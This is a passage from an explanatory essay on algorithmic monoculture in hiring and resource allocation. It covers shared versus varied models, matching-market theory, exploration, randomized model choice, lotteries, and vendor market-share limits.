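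This can leave many cases undecided. On the COMPAS data, almost half of the people would fall below the minimum. Cooper and colleagues set aside fewer cases by combining models into ensembles and then measuring how much the ensembles agreed, but on the census data this raised the error rate among the decided cases from 8% to 14%. If an employer with 2,404 applications referred even a quarter of them to a recruiter, the recruiter would have about 600 to read, which is much of the work the employer bought the software to avoid.

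Referral has an advantage over averaging for the applicant. If ten employers share an ensemble and all refer her case, ten different recruiters will consider it, and they may not all reach the same conclusion. How much this helps her depends on the recruiters. The admissions officers seem to have exercised their own judgment, but Lee and colleagues also cite less encouraging research. In one study, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. In another, Kentucky judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

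Referral also misses people whom all the models misjudge. Lockfisch and colleagues let groups of up to ten models give a diagnosis only when they were unanimous. This generally made the diagnoses more accurate, but on chest X-rays the models still agreed on some wrong answers, and nothing would have alerted a doctor to them.

### Accepting that there is no reason

A decider could instead admit that it had no reason to prefer the model it used. Freiesleben and colleagues think it should then tell people how much the acceptable models disagreed about them, so that they can contest the decision. They support this with a proof. Suppose 30 of 100 equally justified models would accept a borrower and 70 would reject her. Then 70% of the models are wrong if the information about her warrants acceptance, and 30% are wrong if it warrants rejection. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30%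 chance of being wrong about her.

The proof is less useful to a borrower who has already been rejected. If the information about her warrants rejection, the 30 models that would have accepted her are wrong and the lender's model is right. So she can't conclude that her rejection had a 30% chance of being a mistake. She can say that the lender's method was unreliable in cases like hers, which is a good reason to ask for a review but not enough to overturn the decision.

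It also matters how the models disagree. If they all put her close to the cut-off, some just above it and some just below, she is a borderline case, and any system with a cut-off has those. The lender loses little either way, and it may be enough to admit that the decision was close. But if some models put her far above the cut-off and others far below, the lender does not know how risky she is and should look for more information about her, or about people like her, before deciding.

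Creel and Hellman can accept that there is no reason to choose one equally accurate model over another, because a lender that uses any of several good models serves its own purposes well enough. But the existence of several such models sometimes strengthens their objection to everyone using the same one. When equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, employers could use different models without losing accuracy. On Creel's contractualist argument, that applicant therefore has a stronger complaint about being rejected by a shared model than someone whom every good model rejects.

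## Whether variety makes decisions better on the whole

When several employers choose from the same applicants, the quality of their hires depends on how good each employer's judgement is and on how those judgements combine. A model that is more accurate than any single recruiter can therefore lead to worse hiring once every employer uses it. If this happens often, employers have a reason to want variety that is unrelated to fairness to applicants.

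### Two firms and three candidates

The best-known demonstration comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan. In their model, two firms with one job each hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor, but if both firms buy, they get the same ranking.

A small example with three candidates shows what can go wrong. Candidate A is the best, followed by B and then C, and A is so much better that the firms care only about hiring A. Kleinberg and Raghavan use, among other formulas, the Mallows model, which gives each possible ranking a probability proportional to φ^(−*d*). Here *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and φ is higher for more accurate rankings. Let φ be 2 for a firm's own ranking, so that each pair in the wrong order halves the probability. The correct order, A-B-C,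 then has a probability of 8/21, and the reverse order 1/21. Let φ be 2.2 for the vendor's ranking. The firm's own ranking puts A first 57.1% of the time, and the vendor's 60.2%.

The table gives a firm's chance of hiring A.

| | Rival makes its own ranking | Rival buys the vendor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm buys the vendor's ranking | 46.3% | 43.8% |

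Each firm does better to buy, whatever its rival does. But if both buy, each has a 43.8% chance of hiring A, compared with 44.2% if neither buys. The chance that A gets a job at either firm falls from 88.4% to 87.6%.

The difference comes from what happens after the first firm fails to hire A. If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the second firm has to rely on the same list that put the wrong person first, and it then hires A 69% of the time. If each firm makes its own ranking, the second firm hires A 73% of the time, because its ranking is independent of the first firm's. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that wants to hire two people. Under the Mallows model, after hiring its first choice, the committee should meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh instead of taking the runner-up.

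The loss in this example is small, and it arises only if the vendor's ranking puts A first between about 59% and 62% of the time. If the ranking were less accurate, a firm whose rival had bought it would do better to keep its own ranking. If it were more accurate, the two firms would gain by sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates whose values lie between 0 and 1, the average hire is worth about 0.551 if the firms share a ranking and 0.552 if they don't. In another example, the loss is about 4%.

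Sharing a ranking makes no difference under some models of error, such as the Plackett-Luce model, in which each place goes to one of the remaining candidates at random, with better odds for better candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better using its rival's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own. Their result proves that a more accurate shared model can make hiring worse, but not that it usually does.

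### Why the best of many scores can be a good guide

Peng and Garg found a much larger advantage for variety in a market with many firms. In their model, each applicant has a true value *v*, the same for every firm, but a firm sees only a score equal to *v* plus an error. The error is the same at every firm if they share a model, and independent across firms if they use different ones. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and in the simplest version all the firms end up with the same cut-off. An applicant gets a job under a shared model if her single score is above the cut-off, whereas with different models only her highest score has to be above it.

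With enough firms, applicants' highest scores rank them well, even though each one comes from whichever firm overrates the applicant most. Suppose each firm's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. With 25 firms, the most favourable error an applicant receives will be above 0.38 about 95% of the time. Applicants' highest scores are then too high by nearly the same amount, so they put people in nearly the right order.

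In Peng and Garg's example, Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but any single score has a 25% chance of putting Bob ahead. If errors are spread evenly as above, the chance that Bob's best score beats Alice's is about 7% with five independent scores each and less than one in 10,000 with 25. If errors follow a normal curve, the chance falls more slowly as scores are added.

Peng and Garg prove that when firms judge applicants independently, an applicant good enough to deserve one of the jobs becomes almost certain to get one as the number of firms grows, and everyone else becomes almost certain not to. Adding firms doesn't correct the mistakes of a shared model, because each applicant still has only one score. Enough firms with poor but independent judgement will therefore hire better people than any number of firms sharing a good but imperfect model.

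### When the best score is a bad guide

The result depends on very large errors being rare. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the result reverses if such errors are common enough. An applicant's highest score then depends mainly on whether some firm has greatly overrated her. As the number of firms prone to these errors grows, every applicant's chance of a job becomes the same, regardless of ability.

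They compare this to judging students by their best result on unreliable tests. The best of many results is informative if every test is wrong by a few points at most, but taking the average is much safer if a weak student occasionally gets a very high score by accident.

They also simulated 2,000 students competing for 1,000 college places. When errors could not exceed a fixed limit, adding colleges made admissions more accurate. When errors followed a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, adding colleges made admissions more random. When errors followed an exponential distribution, which lies between these two cases, the number of colleges made little difference.

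Real recruiters may sometimes make very large errors. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites research at elite firms in which a recruiter said she loved anyone who played squash. If a few recruiters feel that strongly, a weak candidate who plays squash needs to meet only one of them to be hired. Neither of Peng and Garg's papers measures how common such errors are in real hiring, so the theory alone can't show whether variety would help or hurt.

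Applicants may still prefer a shared model, because in Peng and Garg's basic setup, everyone who gets a job under a shared model gets their first choice. For some good applicants, though, a shared model raises the chance of getting their favourite job but lowers the chance of getting any job.

Peng and Garg checked these results in simulations with 1,000 applicants and ten firms, in which applicants tended to want the same jobs. Variety still led to better hires, and sharing still gave applicants jobs they preferred. But hiring under variety got worse when some applicants applied to more firms than others, because extra applications could put a weaker candidate ahead of a better one.

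### Errors that every firm makes

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that the argument from accuracy counts against every shared model. They first question whether separate decision-makers make independent errors. Human managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Separately built models also often misjudge the same people, as the tests of language models showed.

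Suppose that, in the matching model, each firm's error has a part that all firms share and a part that is its own. With many firms, taking each person's highest score largely removes the firm-specific part, since nearly everyone gets a favourable error from at least one firm. The shared part remains because it raises or lowers all of a person's scores together. An applicant with an accent that every firm marks down can't escape that penalty by applying to more of them. Variety still does better than a single model that has both kinds of error.

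### What firms do when they can choose

Peng and Garg compare a market where every firm must use the shared model with one where no firm does. Hedden and Raghavan reply that real firms can choose whether to use it. If a shared model overlooks good people, a firm that finds another way to assess them can hire them before its rivals do.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* gives a limit on the loss when firms choose their own ranking methods. It extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. When each firm chooses for itself and none could gain by switching, the total value of the people hired is always at least half of what it would be if somebody chose every firm's method for the common good. The "price of anarchy" is the ratio of the higher total to the lower one, so it is never more than two.

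The proof starts from the people each firm would hire under the best choice of methods. When firms choose their methods selfishly, some of these people will have been hired by earlier firms before the firm that would have hired them gets its turn, while others will still be available. If those already hired account for at least half of the total value in the best arrangement, the firms have together achieved at least half of it. If those still available account for more than half, each firm could switch to its method in the best arrangement and do at least as well, on average, as by hiring the person still available to it. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already achieve at least half of the total.

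Firms can lose nearly half the total quality they could have hired. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person from a huge pool in which only two people are any good, one slightly better than the other. One shared ranking always puts the better of the two first but lists everyone else at random. Another reliably puts both near the top, in no particular order. Each firm prefers the first ranking because it might be the one that chooses first. But when both firms use that ranking, they almost always hire just one good person between them. If both had used the second ranking, they would have hired both good people.

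Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the option of sharing a model can do only modest harm. The limit alone does not support that conclusion, because a market would be doing badly if it hired people worth half as much as those it could have hired. Their better evidence is that such losses arise only in contrived examples, and that the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were a few per cent or less.

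The limit also assumes that no hire is worth less than nothing to a firm, although Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model allows for people who cost more than they produce. A ranking must also be at least as likely to put any two people in the right order as in the wrong one. If a biased ranking is up to twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, the limit rises from two to five. If rankings can have any bias, however large, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. The comparison is with the best total that the available methods could produce, which leaves out a good applicant if all of those methods overlook her.

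### A single model that averages many

Hedden and Raghavan's most important reply is that a shared model can contain a variety of judgements. Every firm could use the same ensemble, which averages the separate models' scores.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three systems: one estimate that all firms shared, a separate estimate for each firm, and the average of those separate estimates, shared by all firms. They measured the quality of the people hired on a scale from 0, for the worst possible choice, to 1, for the best. They varied the number of firms and whether the firms hired in turn or all at once, and ran each simulation 1,000 times.

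The shared average always did best. Separate estimates did nearly as well, and the single shared estimate did worst. Averaging works well because independent errors tend to cancel out. The standard deviation of the error is about 0.16 for the average of ten estimates, compared with 0.5 for one estimate. When firms use their estimates separately, each hiring decision uses only part of the information the firms have collectively.

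These results suggest that variety beats an ordinary shared model because it uses more information, not because disagreement is valuable in itself. With ten firms, the separate system has ten independent estimates of each candidate, while the ordinary shared model has one. Anyone who could collect all ten estimates would do better to average them than to leave each firm with only its own.

Collecting all the information that different decision-makers use may be impractical, as Hedden and Raghavan accept. One firm might give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media. A central model that used both would need both for every applicant, and the second might add too little to justify collecting it. If the variety comes from human managers, the central model would need each manager's opinion of every candidate, which would leave little reason to use the model.

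Averaging is much cheaper when the separate judges are already software. Pymetrics, for example, could score the same applicants with hundreds of its own models. Rival companies are less likely to cooperate, and here Hedden and Raghavan's replies conflict. Hedden and Raghavan expect firms to look for new information because it helps them find people their rivals have missed. But if every firm had to add what it learned to a common average, its rivals would benefit as much as it did, and it would have less reason to pay for the information. An averaged model could start out better than a variety of models and then fall behind as firms stopped looking for new information.

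### Learning about people nobody has tried

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, concerns what employers learn over time. Suppose the first few recruiters who see a candidate's profile on a hiring platform happen to scroll past it. The platform may then rate her as a poor candidate and stop showing her profile, so nobody will find out whether the rating was wrong. Computer scientists call trying uncertain options "exploration" and choosing whatever looks best so far "exploitation".

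Hedden and Raghavan start with a simple model in which people choose one at a time between two options. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that nobody knows, and people see results only for options that someone has already chosen. Everyone picks the option with the better record. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) had proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that people who choose this way can settle permanently on the worse option.

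Suppose the better option succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 50%, and everyone starts with the same results from five trials of each. About 9% of the time, the better option will have succeeded at most once. If the worse option did well in its trials, people will choose it. Its success rate will probably stay near 50%, far above the better option's recorded 20% or less, so nobody will have a reason to try the better option again.

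In this model, a shared system means that everyone sees all the earlier results. Variety means that people belong to separate groups, each of which sees only its own results and the starting trials. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, the combined results are more likely to show which option is better if the groups are separate. If a group settles on the worse option with probability *p*, a shared system fails with probability *p*, but separate groups fail only if all *k* of them settle on the worse option, which has probability *p*^*k*. If even one group settles on the better option, both options will have long records, and anyone who sees all the results can tell which is better.

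With *p* at 20%, the chance that all five groups fail would be about 0.03% if their failures were independent. But *p* depends on the starting trials, which all the groups share. Suppose half of all starts are unlucky and give each group a 40% chance of settling on the worse option, while the other half carry no risk. The average risk for one group is still 20%, but the chance that all five fail is about 0.5%, which is 16 times higher. For this reason, models that begin with the same training data will benefit less from variety.

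The theorem also measures what an observer could learn from all the results, but no one in the model sees all of them. Each separate group is as likely to settle on the worse option as the single shared group was, so in the long run just as many people choose badly on average. Variety produces the information needed to correct the mistake, but someone has to combine the groups' results to use it.

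### Whether employers would explore anyway

People sometimes explore without meaning to. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared system can learn enough if its users have different enough needs, or if some ignore its advice or like taking risks. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even a small share of optimists, who give options with short records the benefit of the doubt, can help everyone a great deal.

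Differences between people can replace deliberate exploration, but only under conditions that Banihashem and colleagues call "very strong". The optimists also have to be very optimistic. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises the research as showing that groups still fail to learn when people are only modestly optimistic, and can fail even when they start with many trials.

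Hiring forces some exploration, because firms that share a ranking still have to hire different people. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, varying the number of firms. In each round, every firm hired the candidate it thought best among those still available, and all the firms then saw how every hire had performed. Firms that started with different information made better hires than firms that shared one model of ordinary quality. Their hiring results also gave an outside observer a better idea of who the best candidates were.

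A shared model that started with all the firms' information combined led to much better hires than variety did, and the observer learned roughly as much. But the simulation assumes that firms know how well their rivals' employees are doing, which firms rarely disclose. Without that assumption, a candidate who did well at one firm might remain unknown to the others.

A single model can also be designed to explore. Li and colleagues tested this on records of applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. They compared the firm's recruiters with two models that chose whom to interview. The first picked the applicants it predicted the firm was most likely to hire. The second gave extra credit to applicants it was uncertain about, and updated its predictions as results came in.

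| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees the firm would hire | Interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model that only predicts | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model that also explores | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than the predicting model did, and its picks were still much more likely than the recruiters' picks to be people the firm wanted to hire. Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring rates, because nobody knows how applicants would have done in interviews that never took place. They also mostly measured whether the firm would hire someone, and had performance ratings for only a small number of employees.

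With exploration, the model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than with pure prediction. A single firm may accept that loss because it benefits later from what it learns. A firm that shares a vendor with its competitors has less reason to, since it pays for the unsuccessful interviews while its competitors also benefit from the results. Hedden and Raghavan note that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn experiment on their users, so commercial pressure does not rule out exploration. But they add that companies seldom use the methods that would best balance exploration and exploitation.

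### Someone whom a better system still rejects

All of these models measure a hiring system by the total value of the people hired or the information gained, so a slightly better hire at one firm can make up for a good applicant whom every firm turns away. Kleinberg and Raghavan say that harm to particular applicants is a separate concern from the average quality of decisions.

Suppose jobs are limited, and an averaged model leaves 1,000 well-qualified people without work where separate models would leave 5,000. Creel's contractualist argument then gives little support to separate models, because they would put 4,000 more people in the same position. But each of the 1,000 can still object that every employer has rejected her because of the same mistake, leaving none who might judge her differently. The averaged model's greater accuracy does not answer that objection.

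Averaging can also remove the few favourable judgements that such a person would have received. Bommasani and colleagues tested 495 pymetrics models, and a majority vote among them would have rejected the applicant whom only 52 passed. The models were for different jobs, and the majority may have been right about most of them. But where the 52 models were right, the applicant would have lost a chance at jobs that suited her.

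## How variety can be built in, and what it costs

The best-known proposal for building in variety is to have each employer draw a model at random. If employers drew from the 495 pymetrics models, an applicant rejected by most of them would still pass about one time in ten. The alternatives are to hold lotteries among the applicants, to limit how much of a market one vendor can serve, and to train models so that they misjudge different people.

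### A new draw for every application

The idea of choosing among models at random comes from the courts, which often assign cases to judges this way. Judges differ, so every case should have the same chance of reaching any of them. In *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues observed that replacing all the judges with one algorithm removes this variety. They proposed training several models and choosing one at random for each case. The accuracy of such a system is the average accuracy of its models, so choosing among equally accurate models does not reduce accuracy on average.

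Creel and Hellman recommend the method for hiring. They imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom ten are qualified. Of those ten, one model rejects only Juan, a second rejects only Alice, and a third rejects Bob and Carmelita. No model recommends anyone unqualified. They give the first two models an accuracy of 99.99% and the third 99.98%. With one and two errors in 1,000, the correct figures are 99.9% and 99.8%, but the mistake does not affect their argument.

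Suppose ten employers receive the same applications and each draws one of the three models, with equal odds. An employer rejects Juan only if it draws the first model, so the chance that all ten reject him is (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. The chance is the same for Alice, Bob and Carmelita. A shortlist contains (9 + 9 + 8) / 3 = 8.67 qualified people on average.

| How the employers choose a model | Chance that all ten reject Juan | Qualified people on an average shortlist |
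|---|---|---|
| All ten use the first model | Certain | 9 |
| The vendor draws one of the three for everybody | 1 in 3 | 8.67 |
| Each employer draws one of the three | 1 in 59,049 | 8.67 |
| Each employer draws one of the two best | 1 in 1,024 | 9 |

Drawing at random from all three models produces about 13 wrongful rejections across the ten shortlists, compared with ten if everyone uses the first model, but in that case all ten are rejections of Juan. Employers who don't want to lose about one more qualified candidate for every three shortlists can leave out the weakest model. Juan's risk of being rejected everywhere is then still only about one in a thousand.

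The vendor has to draw a model again for every application to keep this benefit. If it draws one model for all its clients, some qualified applicant is always rejected by every client, and the draw only decides who. If it draws one model for each person and keeps the score on file, much as pymetrics kept people's game results for 330 days, a qualified person with a bad draw would still be rejected by every client.

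An employer can also add variety on its own. If nine employers use the first model and the tenth picks one of the three models at random, the chance that all ten reject Juan falls from certainty to one in three. Each further employer that switches to picking at random divides that chance by three again.

Whether improving Juan's chances reduces anyone else's depends on the number of jobs. If each of the ten employers has one job and all use the first model, one employer will have nobody left on its shortlist while Juan is out of work. With separate draws, he will almost certainly be on some employer's list, so all ten qualified people could find jobs. If there are only nine jobs, one of the ten must go without, and separate draws only spread that risk among them.

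### People whom every model misjudges

Choosing a model at random does not help someone whom every model rejects. This could happen to Williams graduates, for example, if all the models learned from their training data to reject them.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, give some idea of how many people might be in this position. They simulated a hospital choosing patients for an extra-care programme, using an artificial version of the records behind the algorithm that had wrongly used cost as a measure of need. In one setting, the hospital had places for 250 of 1,000 patients, and about 320 qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year. Each model left out roughly a third of the qualified patients, partly because there were too few places. Between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model, even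 though most of the methods used to generate models produced close to a thousand or more.

The figure varied within that range depending on how the researchers produced the models. Retraining on different samples of patients or different facts about them left the fewest people out. Shuffling the order of the training data, or slightly altering a finished model's internal numbers, takes less work but helped less. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim to draw from a thousand models while offering applicants very little variety. The models also shared a bias, giving Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

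Jain and colleagues generally got more variety from a single model by changing how the hospital used its scores. The hospital gave three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores. It then filled the remaining places by lottery, drawing from the next patients in the ranking, twice as many as there were places left. The share of places going to qualified patients fell only from about 87.7% to 86.9%. In a setting with places for half the patients, the loss was about two percentage points.

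Even with this kind of lottery, only about the top 312 patients in the ranking can get one of the 250 places, so a qualified patient whom the model ranks 400th has no chance.

### Lotteries weighted by the strength of a claim

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for such lotteries on moral grounds, using the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. For Broome, a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she get it, for instance because she needs or merits it. A claim is weaker than a right, which settles what must be done whatever other people need, but a person keeps her claim even when someone else would benefit more. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the one who doesn't receive it still had a claim.

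Broome thinks that when a good cannot be divided, a lottery gives each claimant a "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the good itself. In his view, people with equal claims should have equal chances. He finds it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance, so he would give her a slightly smaller chance.

In the simplest version, the decider fills the places one at a time. Each remaining person's chance of getting the next place is her score divided by the sum of the remaining scores. Two patients whose chances of surviving a transplant are 0.51 and 0.49 would have 51% and 49% chances of getting the kidney.

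The rule looks much worse when one claim is much stronger than another. If the survival chances were 0.99 and 0.01, the second patient would still win one time in a hundred. Brad Hooker raised a similar case against Broome, in which one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger. Jain, Creel and Wilson accept the objection and recommend a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed outright, the weakest fail, and chance decides among those in the middle.

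They estimated the effects of a partial lottery in simulations where each decider could accept a quarter of the applicants. Each decider gave half its places to the highest scorers and filled the other half by lottery. When scores followed a normal curve, the lottery made the people selected about 2% less likely to be suitable and, with more than two deciders, reduced the share of applicants everyone rejected by over 20%.

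Another test used Swiss records from 2003 to choose a quarter of unemployed people for help with finding work, aiming to pick those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest scores was right about 63% of the time, and using the same partial lottery instead lowered that figure by 0.8 percentage points.

A lottery limited to people whom the models disagreed about reduced accuracy even less. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on random samples of half the data. People whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got help outright. Those whom only some models ranked there entered a lottery, and their odds rose with the number of models that did. For one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and reduced accuracy by 0.2 points. A lottery for the same number of places among people near the cut-off reduced accuracy by 0.6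 points.

These losses are small partly because the predictions were already poor. When a model is wrong about more than a third of the people it selects, swapping some of them for others with similar scores loses little. A decision-maker with much better predictions might lose more.

Lotteries may also help where an early rejection makes later ones more likely. A lottery at each stage makes it less likely that the same people always lose, if many people have similarly strong claims at the start.

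Broome's argument works better for allocating kidneys than for hiring. If merit gives an applicant a claim to a job, an employer who chooses by shoelace colour ignores that claim and treats the applicant unfairly. Creel and Hellman deny that such an employer wrongs anyone, and Creel is an author of both works. The case for lotteries in hiring is therefore stronger if it rests on repeated exclusion, because that argument doesn't require the applicant to have a claim against any single employer.

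### Whether an intermediate chance is fairer

Hedden and Raghavan question Broome's step from equal claims to unequal ones. His only argument for it is that he finds the alternative implausible. Hedden and Raghavan think fairness may require giving a job to whoever has the strongest claim.

Hedden and Raghavan add that variety might not be fairer even if Broome is right. Suppose the fair chances for two candidates are 0.9 and 0.1. A shared model that always picks the first candidate gives them chances of 1 and 0, each 0.1 away from the fair chance. A mixture of models that gives each candidate a chance of 0.5 is 0.4 away for both. They compare this to soup kitchens. An ideally just society might not have any, but closing them in an unjust society would not make it more just.

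This is a good objection to the idea that any intermediate chance is fairer than none. It is weaker against a lottery whose odds match people's claims, and it depends on those claims being very unequal. Creel and Hellman's ten qualified applicants have equal claims, so each should have a 0.9 chance of making a shortlist with nine places. When everyone uses the first model, Juan's chance is 0.9 too low and the other nine people's chances are each 0.1 too high, a total error of 1.8. If employers draw among the three models, four people have a two-thirds chance and six are certain of a place, so the total error falls to about 1.5, which makes the draw slightly fairer by this measure.

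Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared system can itself be random, since companies often experiment with their software. One vendor could make a separate random draw for every employer in a sector. This brings the two sides closer, because Creel's preferred remedy, as Hedden and Raghavan report it, is for individual firms to randomise, and she does not insist on a variety of vendors with fixed models.

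### Limiting one vendor's share

Creel and Hellman say the conceptually simplest solution is to ban any one company's algorithms from dominating a sector. Employers could not impose such a ban on their own, so a government would have to act.

How much a limit would achieve depends on how far the vendors' mistakes overlap. In the example of a million qualified applicants and ten employers that each wrongly reject a tenth of them, a single shared model shuts out 100,000 people. A limit of 20% could divide the employers among five vendors. If the vendors' mistakes are unrelated, about ten people are shut out. But if half of each vendor's mistakes are shared by all vendors, at least 50,000 people are shut out, however many vendors there are.

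Recent research suggests that using models from different companies may do little to reduce this overlap. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models acting as traders in financial markets, found that errors were more closely correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. Kim and colleagues had found that models from the same developer were somewhat more likely to give the same wrong answers, but both studies found that better models tend to make similar mistakes. If that is also true in hiring, a limit on market share will achieve less as vendors adopt stronger models.

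*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers can overstate how varied a group of models is. An auditor should instead measure how the models behave relative to one another, and check that the measure predicts the failures that matter. In hiring, an auditor could send the same applications to every major vendor and count the qualified applicants they all reject. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* compares such audits to financial regulators' checks for risks across many banks at once. It also raises the possibility of requiring companies to disclose where their models come from, which would help employers avoid buying two versions of the same model.

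Sales are a poor guide to whether models will reject the same people. For example, splitting Pymetrics in two would have done little to stop its models from rejecting the same people if both companies had kept the same games and shared applicants' results.

A limit on market share could also make hiring worse in some ways. Smaller vendors would have less data to learn from, and some employers would have to give up the product they thought best. Investigators would also lose the kind of central records that Bommasani and colleagues relied on.

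### Training models to make different mistakes

A vendor could instead try to build several models that seldom misjudge the same person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether this is possible with only one set of training data. They want every model to be accurate, and the chance that all of them are wrong about a particular person to be about as low as if each had been trained on its own data.

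The most direct method is to divide the data and train each model on a different part. If a model trained this way has a 20% chance of misjudging someone, the chance that three such models all misjudge her is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Dividing the data might also keep a coincidence in it from affecting every model. If a data set contains three Williams graduates who all did badly at work, and the vendor divides it into ten parts, at most three of the ten models can learn to reject Williams graduates.

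Splitting the training data among several models leaves each with less data to train on. To keep ten models as accurate as one trained on all the data, the vendor may need up to ten times as much data. Pymetrics trained some of its models on as few as 50 successful employees, and dividing them among ten models would leave five for each.

Another method is to train each model on all the data but with a different random seed. A new seed may correct a mistake that the old one caused, but if the data gives a misleading picture of someone, nearly every seed will produce a model that misjudges her.

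Cohen and colleagues prove that new seeds help when the training method is "replicable", meaning that if the seed stays the same, training on a different sample of people will seldom change the prediction about a given person. Because a new sample rarely changes the result, most mistakes must come from the seed, which the vendor can change as often as it likes.

In the theorem, *q* is the chance that one model misjudges a person, *ρ* is the chance that a new sample changes the prediction about her, and *k* is the number of models. With probability at least 1 − √*ρ* over the choice of data set, the chance that all *k* models misjudge her is at most (2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*. If *q* is 10% and *ρ* is 1%, the limit for ten models is 0.3^10, or about 1 in 170,000, but it may not hold for up to one data set in ten.

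Replicable training also needs a lot of data. The amount grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/*ρ*², which is 10,000 when *ρ* is 1%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that dividing the data is more practical unless the vendor wants a very large number of models or needs replicability for some other reason.

Neither method helps people who are missing from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose applications look unusual. A data set of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case it contains no evidence that such people are qualified. With 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this there is no substitute for more data.

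A shared foundation model creates a similar problem. Suppose one foundation model in ten leads every product built on it to wrongly reject a certain applicant, and the others never do. If ten vendors build on the same foundation model, there is a 10% chance that all ten will reject her. If each vendor builds on a separately trained foundation model, the chance is one in ten billion. Vendors who share the bad foundation model cannot fix the problem by repeating only their own part of the training.

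Cohen and colleagues prove their results for yes-or-no decisions and leave rankings to later work. They also say little about cases where even the best available model makes mistakes, as it would in hiring. If two models trained on separate data each misjudge 10% of people on average, both might misjudge as few as 1% or as many as 10%, depending on whether the same people are hard for both to judge.

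### Identical applicants with different results

Any system that draws lots can accept one applicant and reject another who is exactly like her. This seems to violate the principle of treating like cases alike, which a single fixed model satisfies.

Creel and Hellman can answer that the system still applies one rule to everybody, and that the random draw of a model is part of that rule. Two identical applicants face the same models with the same odds. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues add that a single cut-off treats almost identical people very differently. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.49 fails and 0.51 passes. If the system chooses at random among models with slightly different cut-offs, two people who differ slightly have only slightly different chances of passing.

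This answer is good enough when there are more deserving people than places, because some of them must be turned away anyway, but not when a person's own case should decide the outcome. Jain, Creel and Wilson exclude criminal justice for this reason. A court must decide each defendant's guilt without comparing her with the others, so drawing lots for the verdict would be unfair.

That seems to conflict with the comparison to judges, since courts use chance to decide who will hear a case. The difference may be that a judge is supposed to reach the right answer, and the defendant can appeal if the judge does not. A random choice among models would be easier to accept in such cases if people could appeal the model's answer too. Job applicants can rarely appeal, but this may matter less because they rarely have a right to the job.

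### Luck in place of reasons

One objection to a lottery is that a good reason for holding it does not explain why a particular person loses. Creel and Hellman partly answer this objection by choosing a model at random from several good ones, instead of adding random noise to a single model's scores. Everyone on the shortlist is then there because a good model judged her to be among the best candidates.

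That reason is more useful to the people who succeed than to those who are rejected. Two of the three models would have accepted Juan, so an employer that rejects him can only say that it happened to draw the third. But an employer that always uses the first model can't explain any better why it chose that model over an equally accurate one. Drawing a model at random makes the role of luck visible and stops Juan from having the same bad luck with every employer.

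Creel and Hellman also think that ranking applicants too finely implies more precision than hiring allows. People can be good employees in many ways, and an employer's data will not capture all of them.

Jain, Creel and Wilson don't consider disagreement among human recruiters an adequate substitute for having employers draw lots. Such disagreement doesn't give people chances that match their claims, and shared prejudices often make the bad results fall on the same groups.

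Randomness does not excuse using a bad model. If a hiring tool finds only two or three of ten qualified applicants, Creel and Hellman would still rather spread its errors among different people than let them fall on the same ones. But they expect employers to want a better tool out of self-interest.

### Checking a system that draws lots

Drawing a model at random for each application makes individual decisions harder to check. An applicant who sends the same application twice may get two different results, and the difference doesn't show whether either one was wrong. A dishonest employer could also keep drawing until it got the result it wanted. To prevent this, the vendor would have to record which model it drew for each application, keep a copy of every model, and allow each applicant only one draw per job opening.

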